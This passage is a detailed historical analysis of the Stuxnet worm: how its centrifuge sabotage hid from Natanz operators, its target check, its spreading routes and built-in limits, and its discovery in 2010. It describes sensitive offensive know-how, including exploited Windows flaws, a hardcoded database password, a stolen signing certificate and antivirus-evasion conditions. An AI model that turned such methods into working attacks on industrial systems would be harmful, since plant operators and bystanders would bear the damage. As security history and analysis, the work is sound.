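The worm did the same to a routine that the controller runs every tenth of a second, which engineers can program to respond to emergencies. Symantec assumed that the plant's version of this routine contained an orderly shutdown. If so, operators who noticed something wrong could not have used that shutdown to stop the machines safely.

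An engineer who inspected the controller would have found nothing unusual, because the inspection went through the component that the worm had replaced on the engineer's computer. If the engineer opened an altered part of the program, the worm removed its additions and displayed the original. It also left its own code out of any list of the controller's contents. Reloading the main program, the natural remedy for a misbehaving controller, put the attack code back, because the worm infected the new version on its way to the controller.

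This disguise depended entirely on the infected computer. An engineer with a clean laptop would have seen the attack code in the controller.

Operators could also have noticed the attack in other ways, and Langner considers the rotor-speed version much less careful than its predecessor. In his laboratory, an infected computer running WinCC, Siemens' monitoring software, queried the controllers every five seconds for data that did not belong in the plant's own program. He says no specialist who looked at this traffic could have missed it. An engineer searching for a fault could also have found that the normal program stopped for most of an hour. Anyone in the cascade hall without ear protection might have heard 164 centrifuges, or several times that number, slow down and speed up together.

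### Did the worm replay old speeds to the operators?

It is well established that Stuxnet showed the operators a recording of normal operation during the valve attack. Many accounts say generally that it did this while it destroyed the centrifuges, but the two main analyses disagree about whether it did so during the rotor-speed attack.

Symantec says the worm recorded the motors' earlier frequencies and, during the sabotage, played them back to WinCC through the functions it intercepted on the Windows computer. Langner calls this claim the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet. He says only the valve attack recorded and replayed signals, and that its method would not have worked on the smaller controller.

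Langner's *Code complexity* (2010) describes the larger controller's routine, which recorded up to 984 inputs, or six times 164. In Langner's account, the rotor-speed attack needed no such routine. The plant's screens read the speeds from the controller's memory, which only the plant's own program updates. While that program was suspended, the memory still held the speed from just before the attack. A healthy centrifuge runs at a constant speed, so the unchanging number looked normal.

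Langner's technical objection, even if correct, does not rule out Symantec's account. It concerns false signals inside the controller, whereas Symantec places the playback on the Windows computer, between the controller and the screen. But Langner also says without qualification that the rotor-speed attack did not record and replay values, which does contradict Symantec.

Symantec devotes only a few lines to the playback and does not show how it worked. A comparison of the two versions by McDonald and colleagues, also at Symantec, offers some indirect support for it. The valve version intercepted nine of the component's functions and the rotor-speed version 16. Five of the seven additional functions read or write a controller's variables, which the worm would have needed to do to change the values on their way to a screen. However, these functions could have had another use.

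Operators saw normal speeds in both accounts. Langner's explanation has the advantage of working with any monitoring software. In Symantec's account, the playback went to WinCC, but Langner could not find a WinCC screen in any footage of the Natanz control rooms, though he allows that WinCC may have run elsewhere in the plant.

### The valve code left inside

The rotor-speed version still contained the valve attack, but a missing function kept it from running. In the valve version, this function built the table of valve addresses the attack needed. When the rotor-speed version called the missing function, an error occurred, and the program continued as if the table existed. It copied the attack code to the controller but never made the change that would have started the attack.

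Symantec's *Updated W32.Stuxnet Dossier Available* said in February 2011 that the company had not documented the code's behaviour earlier because the code was disabled. Langner (2011) disputed that the code was disabled. He thought the missing data might belong to the plant's own program, in which case the worm would have found it on arrival at Natanz. He also had laboratory evidence that the worm searched controllers for other parts of the valve attack, which made little sense if it had never loaded them. He said nobody knew whether the attack had run at Natanz.

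Two years later, McDonald and colleagues published an analysis showing that the valve version built the table itself, so the data had never been part of the plant's program. In a November 2013 paper, Langner also described the valve attack as dormant in the later version.

Analysts learned more about the target from the unused code than from the working code. The rotor-speed attack suggested that the target was centrifuges, because 1,064 Hz is the nominal speed of the IR-1 and 1,410 Hz is close to its breaking point. But Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used converters from either maker. Iran had bought converters from several countries, including Germany and Turkey, and even the international inspectors did not know which ones were in the plant.

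The valve code contained a description of the cascades. According to an update from Albright's institute, quoted in Seenthis' *#stuxnet files*, Langner noticed soon after the institute's report of 22 December 2010 that each cascade at Natanz had 164 centrifuges and that the valve code arranged its devices in six groups of 164.

A month later Langner found a closer match. In 2006 Gholam Reza Aqazadeh, then head of Iran's nuclear programme, had said on television that the cascades had 15 stages. From this and a few other details, scientists calculated how many centrifuges each stage should ideally have. Langner's *Applying Aqazadeh's revelations to Stuxnet forensic analysis* (2011) compared their result with a table in the valve code. Both divided 164 centrifuges into 15 stages, but the code numbered the stages from the opposite end. The largest stage, with 24 centrifuges, was stage five in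 the scientists' calculation and stage ten in the code.

Some other kind of factory might have 164 identical machines, but it is hard to imagine one that also connects them in the stages of an enrichment cascade. Langner calls the dormant code by far the best forensic evidence of the target, and he considers it a serious lapse of secrecy to have left that code in the worm.

### Could another plant have passed the check?

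The working target check contained nothing unique to Natanz. Any plant with a 315 controller, the right communications module and 33 fast motors on Vacon or Fararo Paya converters could have passed. The check did not test the plant's name, the labels on its equipment or the number of machines in a cascade. Fararo Paya is Iranian, but that does not narrow the target down much, because 33 converters from Vacon, a Finnish company, were enough.

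The speed requirement excluded most of industry. Symantec said that a conveyor belt in a packaging plant was an unlikely target, and that the United States controls the export of efficient converters above 600 Hz because they can be used to enrich uranium. It also said it was not an expert on industrial equipment and asked readers what else ran at such speeds. Albright and Stricker answered that converters of this type also drive turbomolecular pumps, which create a high vacuum and are common in high-technology industries. A factory with 33 of these pumps on one suitable controller could have passed the check, and the worm would then have tried to run them at 1,410 Hz, though no such case is known.

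If Symantec's description is complete, the speed test also had a flaw that could make ordinary motors pass as rare high-speed machines. Some converters report frequency in tenths of a hertz, but the attack code assumed those units only for numbers above 1,210. If such a converter were driving an ordinary motor at 100 Hz, it would have reported 1,000, which the code would have accepted as 1,000 Hz. The later command to go to 1,410 would then have set the motor to 141 Hz, about 40 percent faster, which some machines would not tolerate. The attack would still have required at least 33 such motors on the right controller.

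The long count before the first attack gave little additional protection. It kept the code from attacking equipment that ran fast only during a brief test. But nothing in Symantec's account suggests that the count fell when the motors stopped, so equipment in occasional use would have taken longer to reach the threshold.

Stuxnet is not known to have damaged any plant outside Iran. Peachey (2011), in *Is Stuxnet a threat to NPPs?*, reported that Siemens knew of 15 infected systems worldwide by October 2010 and that the worm had activated in none of them. Lasse Reiman of Finland's nuclear safety authority told her that nuclear plants there used the targeted systems in very few places, and that the worst they could expect was a shutdown. Later slides from Siemens (2021) list 24 infected computers with its automation software and no damaged plants known to the company. These figures cover only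 what Siemens heard about, and a sample of 24 computers would rarely include one from a plant with dozens of very fast motors.

Albright and colleagues point out that the check could also have caused the worm to miss centrifuges it was meant to destroy, because parts of Natanz may have used controllers or converters that the worm did not recognise.

The attackers may have had a reason to relax the check. The valve version would have done nothing in an enrichment plant whose labels differed from those at Natanz, whereas the rotor-speed version could have attacked IR-1 centrifuges in any plant with the right controllers and converters. Langner suggests, as a possible benefit of the new design, that this version could have spread by itself to secret Iranian nuclear sites that the attackers did not know about. It would have been harmless there if the check had required Natanz's labels. There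 is no direct evidence that the developers intended this benefit.

### Accidental changes to the larger controller

The disabled valve code was less selective than the working attack. When an engineer used an infected computer to load a program onto a 417 controller, the worm also copied the valve code there and altered the controller's configuration. It did not check first that the target was Natanz, because that check was part of the step that no longer worked.

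The copied code never ran, but Symantec found a way the worm could still do harm. Whenever an engineer changed certain configuration data on a 417, the worm tried to alter three bytes in a numbered data area. The valve version would have created this area for its own table, but the rotor-speed version did not, so there was normally nothing to alter. If the plant's own program used an area with the same number, the worm would have overwritten three bytes of its data and might have disrupted the controller. This was improbable, since a controller of this size has room for thousands of such areas.

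Another change did not depend on coincidence. Controllers can have a routine that runs when a pass through the program takes too long. If a 417 had no such routine, the worm added an empty one. Langner lists emptying this routine among the worm's techniques and says it stops the controller from monitoring its own timing. A plant with no connection to Iran could therefore have lost a safeguard without anyone noticing.

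The 417 is Siemens' top model, and its uses include controlling power plant turbines. Langner warned that 417s could be infected without their owners knowing, because a Siemens presentation suggested that even the company was unaware of the valve code. Nobody has reported a malfunction from these changes, but engineers would have had trouble tracing a brief fault to the worm when the controller showed them a clean program.

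## How Stuxnet spread and what limited its spread

Stuxnet's target check determined what the worm would damage but did not affect where it spread. From June 2009 the worm could copy itself to most Windows computers that shared a network or a USB stick with an infected one, whether or not they had any Siemens software. Its developers built in several limits on its spread, but each restricted only a single route, USB stick or computer, or took effect only years later, so the outbreak could keep growing.

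### The routes from June 2009

USB sticks mattered because they could carry Stuxnet across an air gap. Symantec expected the worm to spread through an organisation's local network first and to need a stick mainly for the last step, reaching an engineer's laptop that never joined an untrusted network.

On a local network, the worm tried several ways to get into other computers. The simplest was through shared folders. It went through the user accounts it found and copied itself wherever one of them had permission to write to another computer's disk. This method relied on ordinary sharing permissions and didn't require a software flaw.

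Stuxnet also exploited two flaws in Windows. One was in the service that shares printers. The security magazine Hakin9 had described it in April 2009, two months before the worm's release, but Microsoft did not fix it until September 2010, after Symantec had found that Stuxnet used it. The other was in the service that shares files. Microsoft had fixed it in October 2008, so the worm could exploit it only on computers without the fix.

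The remaining routes led towards industrial plants. Siemens had built a fixed database password into its monitoring software, WinCC, and the worm used this password to log in from another computer and plant a copy of itself. It also infected Step 7 projects, as the valve version had done. It skipped projects unused for three and a half years and the software's sample projects, neither of which was likely to lead to a working plant.

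### How copies updated one another behind the air gap

Every infected computer listened for other copies of the worm on its local network. When two copies made contact, they compared version numbers, and the newer one replaced the older. The worm also updated itself when an engineer opened an infected Step 7 project that contained a newer version than the one on the computer.

As with the valve version, the operators could reach computers with no internet connection. A copy on a connected computer could fetch a new version from one of two servers, in Malaysia and Denmark, and pass it on. If an air gap cut off the plant completely, someone still had to carry the new version in on a laptop or USB stick.

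An update brought new settings as well as new code. The settings included most of the limits on spreading, so the operators could tighten or loosen those limits in copies they had already released. One setting made the worm remove itself from USB sticks instead of infecting them.

The worm could also delete itself from a Windows computer. But Langner found nothing in it that could disable the attack code on a controller, and he concluded that the attackers had no technical way to call off the sabotage. In August 2010, Iran's national telecommunications provider blocked the connection to the servers, and the attackers lost what control they had.

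### What the versions of 2010 added

The March 2010 version of Stuxnet spread much more easily through USB sticks than the June 2009 version. The earlier version used autorun, a Windows feature that takes instructions from a file on the stick, to add a second "Open" command to the stick's menu. A user who chose that command started the worm. The March version exploited a zero-day vulnerability in the way Windows displays shortcuts, the small icons that point to other files, so just viewing the stick's contents started the worm.

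The March version also hid its files on the stick. According to Symantec, this kept people from noticing the infection before they passed the stick on and from tracing its source afterwards. The developers signed the worm's drivers, the components that run deep inside Windows, with a certificate stolen from the Taiwanese chip maker Realtek, so Windows treated the drivers as Realtek's software. The June 2009 drivers were unsigned.

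The ways Stuxnet spread over local networks hardly changed between versions. A comparison by McDonald and colleagues lists the same ones for the June 2009, March 2010 and April 2010 versions. The April version differed only slightly from the March one, and one of the changes was a later date on which the worm would stop spreading by USB stick.

### The built-in limits

| Limit | What it did | What it left open |
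|---|---|---|
| No random internet addresses | The worm tried only computers on a network it was already in | Travel by stick, laptop, project file or private link between offices |
| Three infections per stick | The worm deleted itself from a stick that had infected three computers | Any number of other sticks |
| 21 days | A computer stopped putting the worm on sticks three weeks after its infection | Newly infected computers, each with three weeks of its own |
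| Cut-off for the printer flaw, 1 June 2011 | The worm stopped using this flaw | All other routes |
| Conditions on the file-sharing flaw | The worm used this flaw only where the antivirus definitions dated from before 2009 | All other routes |
| Stop date, 24 June 2012 | The worm infected no new computers | Three years of spreading |
| Marker | The worm did not install itself on a computer with a certain number in its settings | Every computer without the number |

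Stuxnet's use of the file-sharing flaw had a separate cut-off date of 1 January 2030. This cut-off could never take effect because the worm's general stop date came more than 17 years earlier.

Early accounts of the 21-day limit differ. Schneier (2010), in *The Story Behind The Stuxnet Virus*, wrote that the worm was supposed to erase itself after 21 days but did not, and wondered whether this was a programming mistake. Liam O Murchu, a Symantec researcher, described the limit as a three-week window for moving to other machines on a network, according to Computerworld's *why did stuxnet worm spread*. In the full analysis he co-wrote, the limit applies only to USB sticks, and the worm stays on the computer. If that is right, the behaviour that puzzled Schneier was not a malfunction. The analysis also lists a "day count" among the settings for spreading but gives no value or explanation, so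 the network routes may have had a similar limit.

### Limits that helped the worm reach its target

Random scanning could not have carried Stuxnet across the air gap at Natanz, so leaving it out was not necessarily a sign of restraint. Langner thinks the developers had lost physical contact with a trusted carrier and needed a worm that would spread through working relationships into the plant.

The worm spread to the rest of the world through the same relationships. In Langner's example, a contractor who works at Natanz takes an infected laptop to another client, such as a cement plant. The plant's other contractors connect their laptops to its network and carry the worm further. Eventually someone opens a private connection over the internet to a distant office. The worm can use shared folders across that connection just as it does within a building, so it can reach another continent without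 trying random addresses.

### Limits that helped it stay hidden

O Murchu inferred from the stick counter that the attackers "did not want Stuxnet to spread very far". Secrecy alone would have been enough reason to limit its spread. If each infected computer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of bringing the worm to an expert's attention, the chance that the worm stays hidden with 1,000 infected computers is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 percent. With 100,000 infected computers, it is about 1 in 22,000.

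Other conditions in the code fit this reading. The worm copied itself to a USB stick only if the stick already held at least three files and had five megabytes free. Symantec gives no reason for this, but unexpected files would be easier to notice on an empty stick, and a sudden lack of space would be easier to notice on one that was nearly full. Before installing itself, the worm checked which security products were running and adapted its installation method to them. The installation failed if the worm found one of the few product versions it could not get past.

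The condition on antivirus definitions is the clearest case of a limit that makes sense only as a way to avoid an alarm or a failed attempt. Stuxnet attacked through the file-sharing flaw only if a computer's antivirus definitions were old. Another worm, Conficker, had made the flaw notorious by 2009, and up-to-date antivirus software was likely to recognise an attack through it. The condition did nothing to protect the owners of computers with old definitions, who were already the least protected people on the network.

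The marker is harder to classify. Schneier thought it identified computers that already had the worm. Symantec considers that possible but also suggests that it meant "do not infect". The order of the worm's checks favours Symantec's second reading. The installer first looked for the marker and stopped if it found it. It compared its own version with any copy already on the computer only after that check. If every infected computer had carried the marker, the installer would have stopped before comparing versions and could not have replaced an old version with a new one in this way.

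A "do not infect" marker would have helped developers handle a live worm without infecting their own computers. They could also have set it on other computers they wanted to spare, but nobody has reported finding it on a bystander's machine. The marker's number can be read as the date 9 May 1979, when Iran executed Habib Elghanian, a prominent Iranian Jew. Symantec warns against using the date to infer who wrote the worm, since attackers would naturally want to implicate someone else.

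### Did lawyers limit the worm to protect bystanders?

The best-known argument that the limits were meant to protect bystanders comes from Richard Clarke, a senior counterterrorism official under three US presidents. In Smithsonian Magazine's interview *Richard Clarke on Who Was Behind the Stuxnet Attack*, which had appeared by March 2012, he said the worm felt as if it had been "written by or governed by a team of Washington lawyers". Clarke had sat through many meetings in which government lawyers reviewed proposals for covert action, and he said they always tried to limit the effects to prevent collateral damage.

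Clarke inferred the lawyers' involvement from the worm's style. He did not claim to have seen the operation's files or spoken to the lawyers. Most of his evidence was the target check, which he described as a series of questions about the network, the Siemens software and the make of the electrical motor. The check supports his view because it kept the payload idle on bystanders' computers. But it also helped the attackers, since a worm that broke machinery in unrelated factories would soon have attracted investigators.

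Clarke said that the worm had an expiry date, or "time to live", which somehow failed, and that the worm "got loose" as a result. He suggested that it may have failed because computers with pirated software often have their clocks set to the wrong year.

The dates do not support this. The general stop date was 24 June 2012, at least three months after the interview, so it could not yet have failed. It would not have prevented the spread in 2010 even on computers with correct clocks. A wrong clock would not necessarily have defeated the 21-day limit either. If the worm measured the start and end of the three weeks on the same computer, a clock set to 1998 would still have counted 21 days, unless someone kept turning it back.

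The stop date is still the limit that best fits Clarke's reading. It guaranteed that the worm would not infect strangers' computers indefinitely, and it did little to help the attackers reach Natanz. But they set it almost exactly three years after the first release. Lawyers who mainly wanted to protect bystanders could have asked for a limit of a few months, extended with each update.

Schneier raised a more basic objection, asking why the worm did not erase itself when it detected that it was in the wrong network. One answer is that it had to spread through ordinary office computers to reach its target. A copy that deleted itself from every computer without Siemens software could not have passed through a supplier's front office to an engineer's laptop. Symantec suggests that the attackers may have considered infecting outsiders necessary for this reason.

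That answer explains why the worm did not delete itself at once, but not why it stayed for good. The developers had a removal routine and a 21-day clock, and they could have combined them so that a copy deleted itself from any computer where it found no Siemens software within three weeks. They did not, perhaps because they wanted old copies to remain as relays for updates.

The worm also sent its operators information about the computers it infected, including their names, network addresses and whether they had the Siemens software. Langner concludes that the attackers expected and accepted infections outside the target and were eager to monitor them, partly because the reports could identify the contractors at Natanz and their other clients. Roel Schouwenberg of the Russian security company Kaspersky told Computerworld that as long as nobody claimed responsibility, the attackers had nothing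 to lose by letting the worm spread.

There is therefore good evidence that Stuxnet's developers limited its damage out of concern for bystanders, but only weak evidence that they limited its spread for the same reason. Although lawyers may well have reviewed the operation, the limits on spread look more like an attempt to avoid detection.

### Why a cap on each stick did not end the outbreak

A simple calculation shows how a worm can obey a strict limit and still keep growing. Suppose each infected computer passes the worm to one stick. With probability one half, the stick goes on to infect three more computers, after which the worm deletes itself from the stick. Otherwise the stick infects none. On average, each infection then causes

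1 × 3 × ½ = 1.5

new ones. The table starts with ten infected computers and shows the average number of new infections in each generation, rounded to whole computers. For comparison, it includes a less infectious worm with the same cap, whose sticks succeed with probability 0.3, and a worm without a cap, whose successful sticks each infect six computers.

| Generation | Cap of three, probability 0.3 | Cap of three, probability 0.5 | No cap, six computers, probability 0.5 |
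|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 9 | 15 | 30 |
| 2 | 8 | 23 | 90 |
| 3 | 7 | 34 | 270 |
| 4 | 7 | 51 | 810 |
| 5 | 6 | 76 | 2,430 |
| 6 | 5 | 114 | 7,290 |
| 7 | 5 | 171 | 21,870 |
| 8 | 4 | 256 | 65,610 |
| 9 | 4 | 384 | 196,830 |
| 10 | 3 | 577 | 590,490 |

With a probability of one half, the cap reduces the number of new infections in the tenth generation from more than half a million to 577. But the outbreak is still growing by 50 percent in each generation, and by then it has infected about 1,710computers in all. It shrinks only if each infected computer infects fewer than one other on average. With one stick per computer and a cap of three, that requires a probability below one third. The developers could choose the cap, but the probability depended on how people used their sticks.

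They did not cap the number of sticks either. An infected computer could put the worm on any suitable stick that someone plugged in during the three weeks. If each computer infects *s* sticks, each stick succeeds with probability *p*, and the worm infects another *n* computers through networks and project files, the average is

3*sp* + *n*.

With two sticks per computer and a probability of one half, the sticks alone give an average of 3, the same growth as in the column without a cap. If *n* is greater than 1, the outbreak grows even if the sticks infect nothing.

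The averages hide a large element of chance. Let *q* be the probability that a chain of infections starting from one computer eventually dies out. Either the computer's stick infects nobody, or it infects three computers and all three of their chains die out, so

*q* = ½ + ½*q*³.

The solution below 1 is about 0.62, so a single release of this worm would die out in about 62 percent of cases, even though each infection causes well over one new infection on average. But the attackers started at least ten separate chains, and the chance that ten would all die out is 0.62¹⁰, or less than 1 percent.

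The real outbreak was similarly uneven. Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* (2014) reports that the attackers infected one Iranian automation company three times. The infections of June 2009 and May 2010 hardly spread beyond it, but the one in March 2010 led to the worldwide outbreak. Kaspersky attributes this to the worm reaching Iran's largest steel maker, which had a great many computers and links to dozens of other firms. A model that treats every computer as equally likely to spread the worm leaves out such hubs, and a single hub can affect the spread more than any cap.

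Nobody knows how many other computers an infected computer passed Stuxnet to on average. In the chains of infection that Symantec reconstructed, it was usually just one. Symantec attributes this partly to the limit on how many computers each USB stick could infect, but mostly to the small number of copies it had recovered. It expects that more copies would have revealed more branches.

Kaspersky blamed the wider spread on "errors or design flaws", and Grooten (2014) repeated the claim in *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets*. Neither identified them. The calculation shows that the worm could have spread widely even with every limit working as designed.

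A cap on the length of each chain of infections would have guaranteed that the spread eventually ended. For example, each copy could have counted the steps since the first infection and stopped spreading at the tenth. It already had the information to do this, in a log of the computers on its path. But with such a cap, the worm might not have reached the laptop the attackers needed, which could have been eleven steps away.

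### How restraint loosened between versions

The way Stuxnet spread changed most in June 2009. The valve version had spread only when people exchanged Siemens projects, and it used no flaw in Windows. Its successor could infect computers that had nothing to do with Siemens controllers, and it could spread across a local network without human help.

The change of March 2010 was narrower but may have had more effect. The March version kept the counter of three, which O Murchu described as part of the worm's original method of infection, but made it easier for a stick to infect a computer. In the calculation above, this leaves the cap unchanged and raises the probability. An increase from 0.3 to 0.5 would be enough to turn a shrinking outbreak into a growing one. There are no measurements of the real probabilities, but the March version accounts for 69 percent of the infections that Symantec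 traced.

Langner attributes the loosening partly to the loss of a trusted carrier. He also thinks the attackers had become less worried about discovery. The new version exploited many Windows flaws, which made it far easier to recognise as malicious than the old one. He believes new organisations had joined the operation and shifted its centre to Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters. He suggests that discovery could even have benefited the attackers by showing the world what such a weapon could do, but he calls it a stretch to say they wanted to be discovered.

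The loss of a carrier is plausible, but the code cannot confirm it. Langner also suggests that other contractors, whom the attackers could not reach directly, may have installed the system that drove the centrifuges. The attackers still had some access to Iranian companies. According to Kaspersky, the June 2009 version infected its first computer within hours of being completed, too soon for a USB stick to have travelled there from the developers. The attackers infected the same computer again in April 2010. If the recorded times are right, they had a fast and lasting way into a supplier and lacked only a way from there into the plant.

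The loss of a carrier also explains the June 2009 version of the worm better than the March 2010 version. By March 2010, the worm had been spreading on its own for nine months, so the loss does not explain why the developers made it more infectious.

The claim that the attackers cared less about discovery fits their move away from the valve version, but between June 2009 and March 2010 they put more effort into concealment by hiding files on USB sticks and signing drivers. This evidence against the claim is not conclusive, because both measures also helped the worm spread. People are more likely to share a stick that looks clean, and Langner points out that newer versions of Windows might have rejected unsigned drivers.

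Schouwenberg offered a different explanation to Computerworld in 2010, which he called a guess. He said that the 2009 version had probably missed its target, and that the attackers then risked secrecy by releasing a more infectious one. This explains the timing of the March version. But he believed that the earlier version had spread by USB sticks alone, and McDonald and colleagues later showed that it already had all the network routes. O Murchu agreed that the first version might have failed to reach all its targets, but said the code contained no clear clues.

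Later reporting on the Dutch agent at Natanz offers some support for the idea of a lost carrier. The Jerusalem Post's *Secret Dutch mole aided Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuke program* suggests that the agent's loss of access to the plant may have led the Mossad to use the worm more aggressively, reportedly against American advice. This is the newspaper's interpretation of an account based on anonymous sources. It also conflicts with Langner's view that newcomers on the American side loosened the restraints.

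## Discovery in 2010 and the infections outside Natanz

VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Minsk, Belarus, discovered Stuxnet in June 2010 after a customer in Iran reported that its Windows computers kept crashing and restarting. The rotor-speed version had been spreading for a year by then. Symantec's software had already flagged copies of it, but only under the generic label "Trojan Horse".

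### The crashes in Iran

Sergey Ulasen, who led the team behind VirusBlokAda's antivirus software, later joined Kaspersky and described the discovery in *The Man Who Found Stuxnet* (Kaspersky, 2011). He first suspected a faulty Windows setup or a conflict between programs, but changed his mind when he heard that many computers on the customer's network had the same problem, including some with a fresh copy of Windows. The Iranian security expert who had reported the problem was a friend, and one Saturday the two tried to solve it by phone while Ulasen was at a wedding. The following Monday, Ulasen connected to an infected computer remotely and, after much effort, found the worm.

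Ulasen and his colleagues worked out that the worm exploited a zero-day and that its drivers carried a genuine certificate, which someone must have stolen. Symantec dates VirusBlokAda's report to 17 June. VirusBlokAda tried to warn Microsoft and Realtek privately, but Ulasen says it got no proper response. According to Zetter (2011) in Wired, it went public on a security forum on 12 July. Zetter writes that Microsoft was already preparing a fix, but Ulasen remembers reaching Microsoft's security team only after the publicity, with help from Andreas Marx of the testing organisation AV-Test.

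Iran's authorities never responded officially, and Ulasen's friend asked to remain anonymous. Ulasen did not name the customer either, so it is unclear whether the crashing computers belonged to a supplier through which the worm could reach Natanz or to someone unconnected to the plant.

### From suspected spying to sabotage

The security researcher Frank Boldewin was the first to connect the worm with Siemens' monitoring software. At first this made the worm seem less interesting, because it collected data about Siemens projects and so looked like a tool for copying a competitor's factory. Zetter reports that most antivirus companies updated their products to detect it and then stopped studying it.

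Liam O Murchu at Symantec kept analyzing the worm because of its size. It was about 500 kilobytes, while most malicious programs were 10 to 15. Large ones usually contained a picture, such as a fake banking page, but this one contained only code and data. Symantec's offices in Japan, Europe and California passed the work between them, and on 6 August the company reported that the worm could insert hidden code into a controller.

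That made sabotage possible, but the researchers did not know the target. O Murchu's colleague Eric Chien recalled that for a long time they thought the worm might have spread in Iran only because computers there had outdated security software. If so, it might also damage a water-treatment plant or a train-control system in the United States.

Symantec presented its full analysis at the Virus Bulletin conference on 30 September 2010. Grooten recalls that O Murchu had written a program that inflated a balloon, then altered it with malicious code so that the pump kept running until the balloon burst. Kaspersky said that year that only a state could have backed such an attack, but it did not yet have enough evidence to name the attackers or the target.

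The evidence for Natanz grew stronger in November. Foreign Policy Blogs' *Smoking-Gun Analysis Links Stuxnet to Natanz* (2010) recalled an earlier German analysis that had attributed the worm to a government and named Natanz as a likely target. The article also presented Symantec's new work as convincing. That work identified frequency converters as the equipment under attack. On 15 November Langner published his finding about the replayed sensor readings, and the match with the 164 centrifuges of a cascade followed that winter. Symantec's own summary still gave a gas pipeline or a power plant as examples of the target in its February 2011 edition.

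### About 100,000 infected computers

Symantec has published two sets of figures on the outbreak. The larger set comes from reports that infected computers sent to the attackers' two servers. The companies that managed the servers' domain names had already blocked this traffic, and Symantec persuaded them to redirect it to one of its own computers. It began receiving the reports on 20 July 2010. They included whether each infected computer had Step 7.

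About 38,000 computers reported within a week. Zetter gives these figures:

| Country | Infected computers | Share of the total | With Step 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 22,000 | 58% | 217 |
| Indonesia | 6,700 | 18% | not given |
| India | 3,700 | 10% | not given |
| United States | fewer than 400 | about 1% | 16 |

By 29 September the count had reached about 100,000 infected computers, which used more than 40,000 internet addresses in over 155 countries. About 60 percent of the computers were in Iran. That share was unusual because Iran had never ranked high in earlier outbreaks, which usually hit South Korea and the United States hardest.

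The method could count only infected computers with internet access, so it missed any behind an air gap, including the engineers' laptops that the attackers most wanted to reach. This may partly explain why only one in a hundred of the Iranian computers it counted had Step 7.

New reports from Iran stopped on 22 August. Symantec attributes this to Iran blocking the connection to the servers rather than to the infections ending. If the worm kept spreading there, Iran's true share of infections was higher than 60 percent.

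The rise from 38,000 to 100,000 is also a poor measure of how fast the worm was spreading. Symantec counted a computer when it first received that computer's report, which might have been months after the infection. It never counted computers that their owners had cleaned before 20 July. Kaspersky wrote in 2014 of hundreds of thousands of infected computers, but did not say how it arrived at that number. Symantec's figure is better because its method is public, but it is probably too low.

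### Ten first infections at five companies

The second set of figures comes from the log that Stuxnet carried from computer to computer. Each time it infected a computer, it added the time and the computer's name, address and network domain (the name under which an organisation groups its computers). A copy found on the tenth computer in a chain therefore lists the nine before it. O Murchu described the log as an "embedded and ordered list", according to Dark Reading's *Stuxnet Patient Zero Attack Targets Revealed*.

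Symantec collected 3,280 different copies from its own sources and from ESET, F-Secure, Kaspersky, Microsoft, McAfee and Trend Micro. Together the copies contained records of about 12,000 infections in 1,800 network domains. All of the infections traced back to ten initial ones at five organisations, each with a presence in Iran.

Symantec did not name the five. Kaspersky, which had spent two years collecting more than 2,000 copies, identified them in 2014 from the computer and domain names in the logs. The dates in this table are Symantec's:

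| Organisation | Business | First infections |
|---|---|---|
| Foolad Technic | Automation, mostly for steel and power plants | 23 June 2009, 26 April 2010 |
| Behpajooh | Industrial automation | 28 June 2009, 23 March 2010, 13 May 2010 |
| Neda | Automation for power, cement, oil and gas | 7 July 2009 |
| Control-Gostar Jahed | Industrial automation | 19 July 2009 |
| "Kala", probably Kalaye Electric | Development and manufacture of centrifuges | 11 May 2010, on three computers |

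Some of these identifications are more certain than others. Behpajooh's domain was its own name. Foolad Technic's was "ISIE", which Kaspersky first mistook for an engineering society and needed a long time to trace. "Kala" could also mean Kala Naft, another company under sanctions, but Kaspersky thinks Kalaye Electric is more likely because it was the main manufacturer of the IR-1. The two security companies also disagree on when Control-Gostar Jahed was infected. Kaspersky dates the infection to 7 July 2009, the same day as Neda's.

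Symantec says that a single USB stick infected all three computers at Kala, the most that the worm's counter allowed.

The ten infections spread to very different extents. In Kaspersky's logs, the worm never left Neda or Control-Gostar Jahed. The Behpajooh infection of March 2010 spread the furthest. On 24 April it reached a domain called MSCCO, which most likely belonged to Mobarakeh Steel, and by July it had reached companies in Russia and Belarus.

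The March 2010 version accounts for 69 percent of the 12,000 infections. The code alone cannot explain this, because the almost identical April version caused far fewer. Symantec suggests that the attackers may have released the March version in a better place, perhaps a department with weaker security, or that the sample may be misleading. The March version also had a head start of about five weeks, which matters because infections multiply.

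The sample covers about an eighth as many infections as the server count, and it came from security companies, which are more likely to obtain copies from organisations that use their products. Few copies of the June 2009 version survived, so the sample probably understates its spread. The recorded times depend on the infected computers' clocks. Symantec also thinks there was probably a fourth version, which nobody has recovered. These gaps affect the estimated size of each branch much more than its starting point, because even a single copy contains the whole route back to the first computer.

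### Did the worm escape from Natanz?

The best-known explanation of the worldwide spread is that Stuxnet escaped from the plant by mistake. David Sanger reported it in The New York Times in June 2012, citing participants in the operation. In this account, an error in a new version of the code let the worm spread to an engineer's computer when he connected it to the centrifuges. He later left Natanz and connected the computer to the internet. The worm did not detect that it was outside the plant and copied itself around the world. One official told President Obama that the Israelis had probably modified the code.

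Sanger had first assumed that intelligence officers released the worm on the internet, hoping it would get into the plant. "In fact, we had it backward," he said in WGBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012).

Langner says the worm cannot have escaped this way. An infected controller holds only the payload, not the code that infects Windows computers, so a laptop cannot catch the worm from it. The worm also did not spread across the open internet by itself. Langner proposes instead that it escaped through contractors' laptops and private connections between offices.

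Larry Constantine, who had helped design some of Siemens' programming tools, made the same two objections in an interview quoted in *Another Stuxnet Post* (Schneier, 2012). He also said that the worm had never been widespread, which is hard to reconcile with 100,000 infected computers, and that its last revision was in March 2010, although Symantec lists one from April. He later conceded that he might have some details wrong and was not an expert on industrial security.

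The objection about controllers disproves Sanger's account as he told it, but the engineer's laptop could have caught the worm another way. A reader of Schneier's blog suggested that it came from another computer on the plant's network. Constantine replied that a computer is always cut off from everything else while it is connected to a controller. That seems too absolute, since Stuxnet could start attacks on several controllers from one Windows computer. An infected Step 7 project could also have passed the worm to the laptop. Someone may well have carried Stuxnet out of Natanz at some point.

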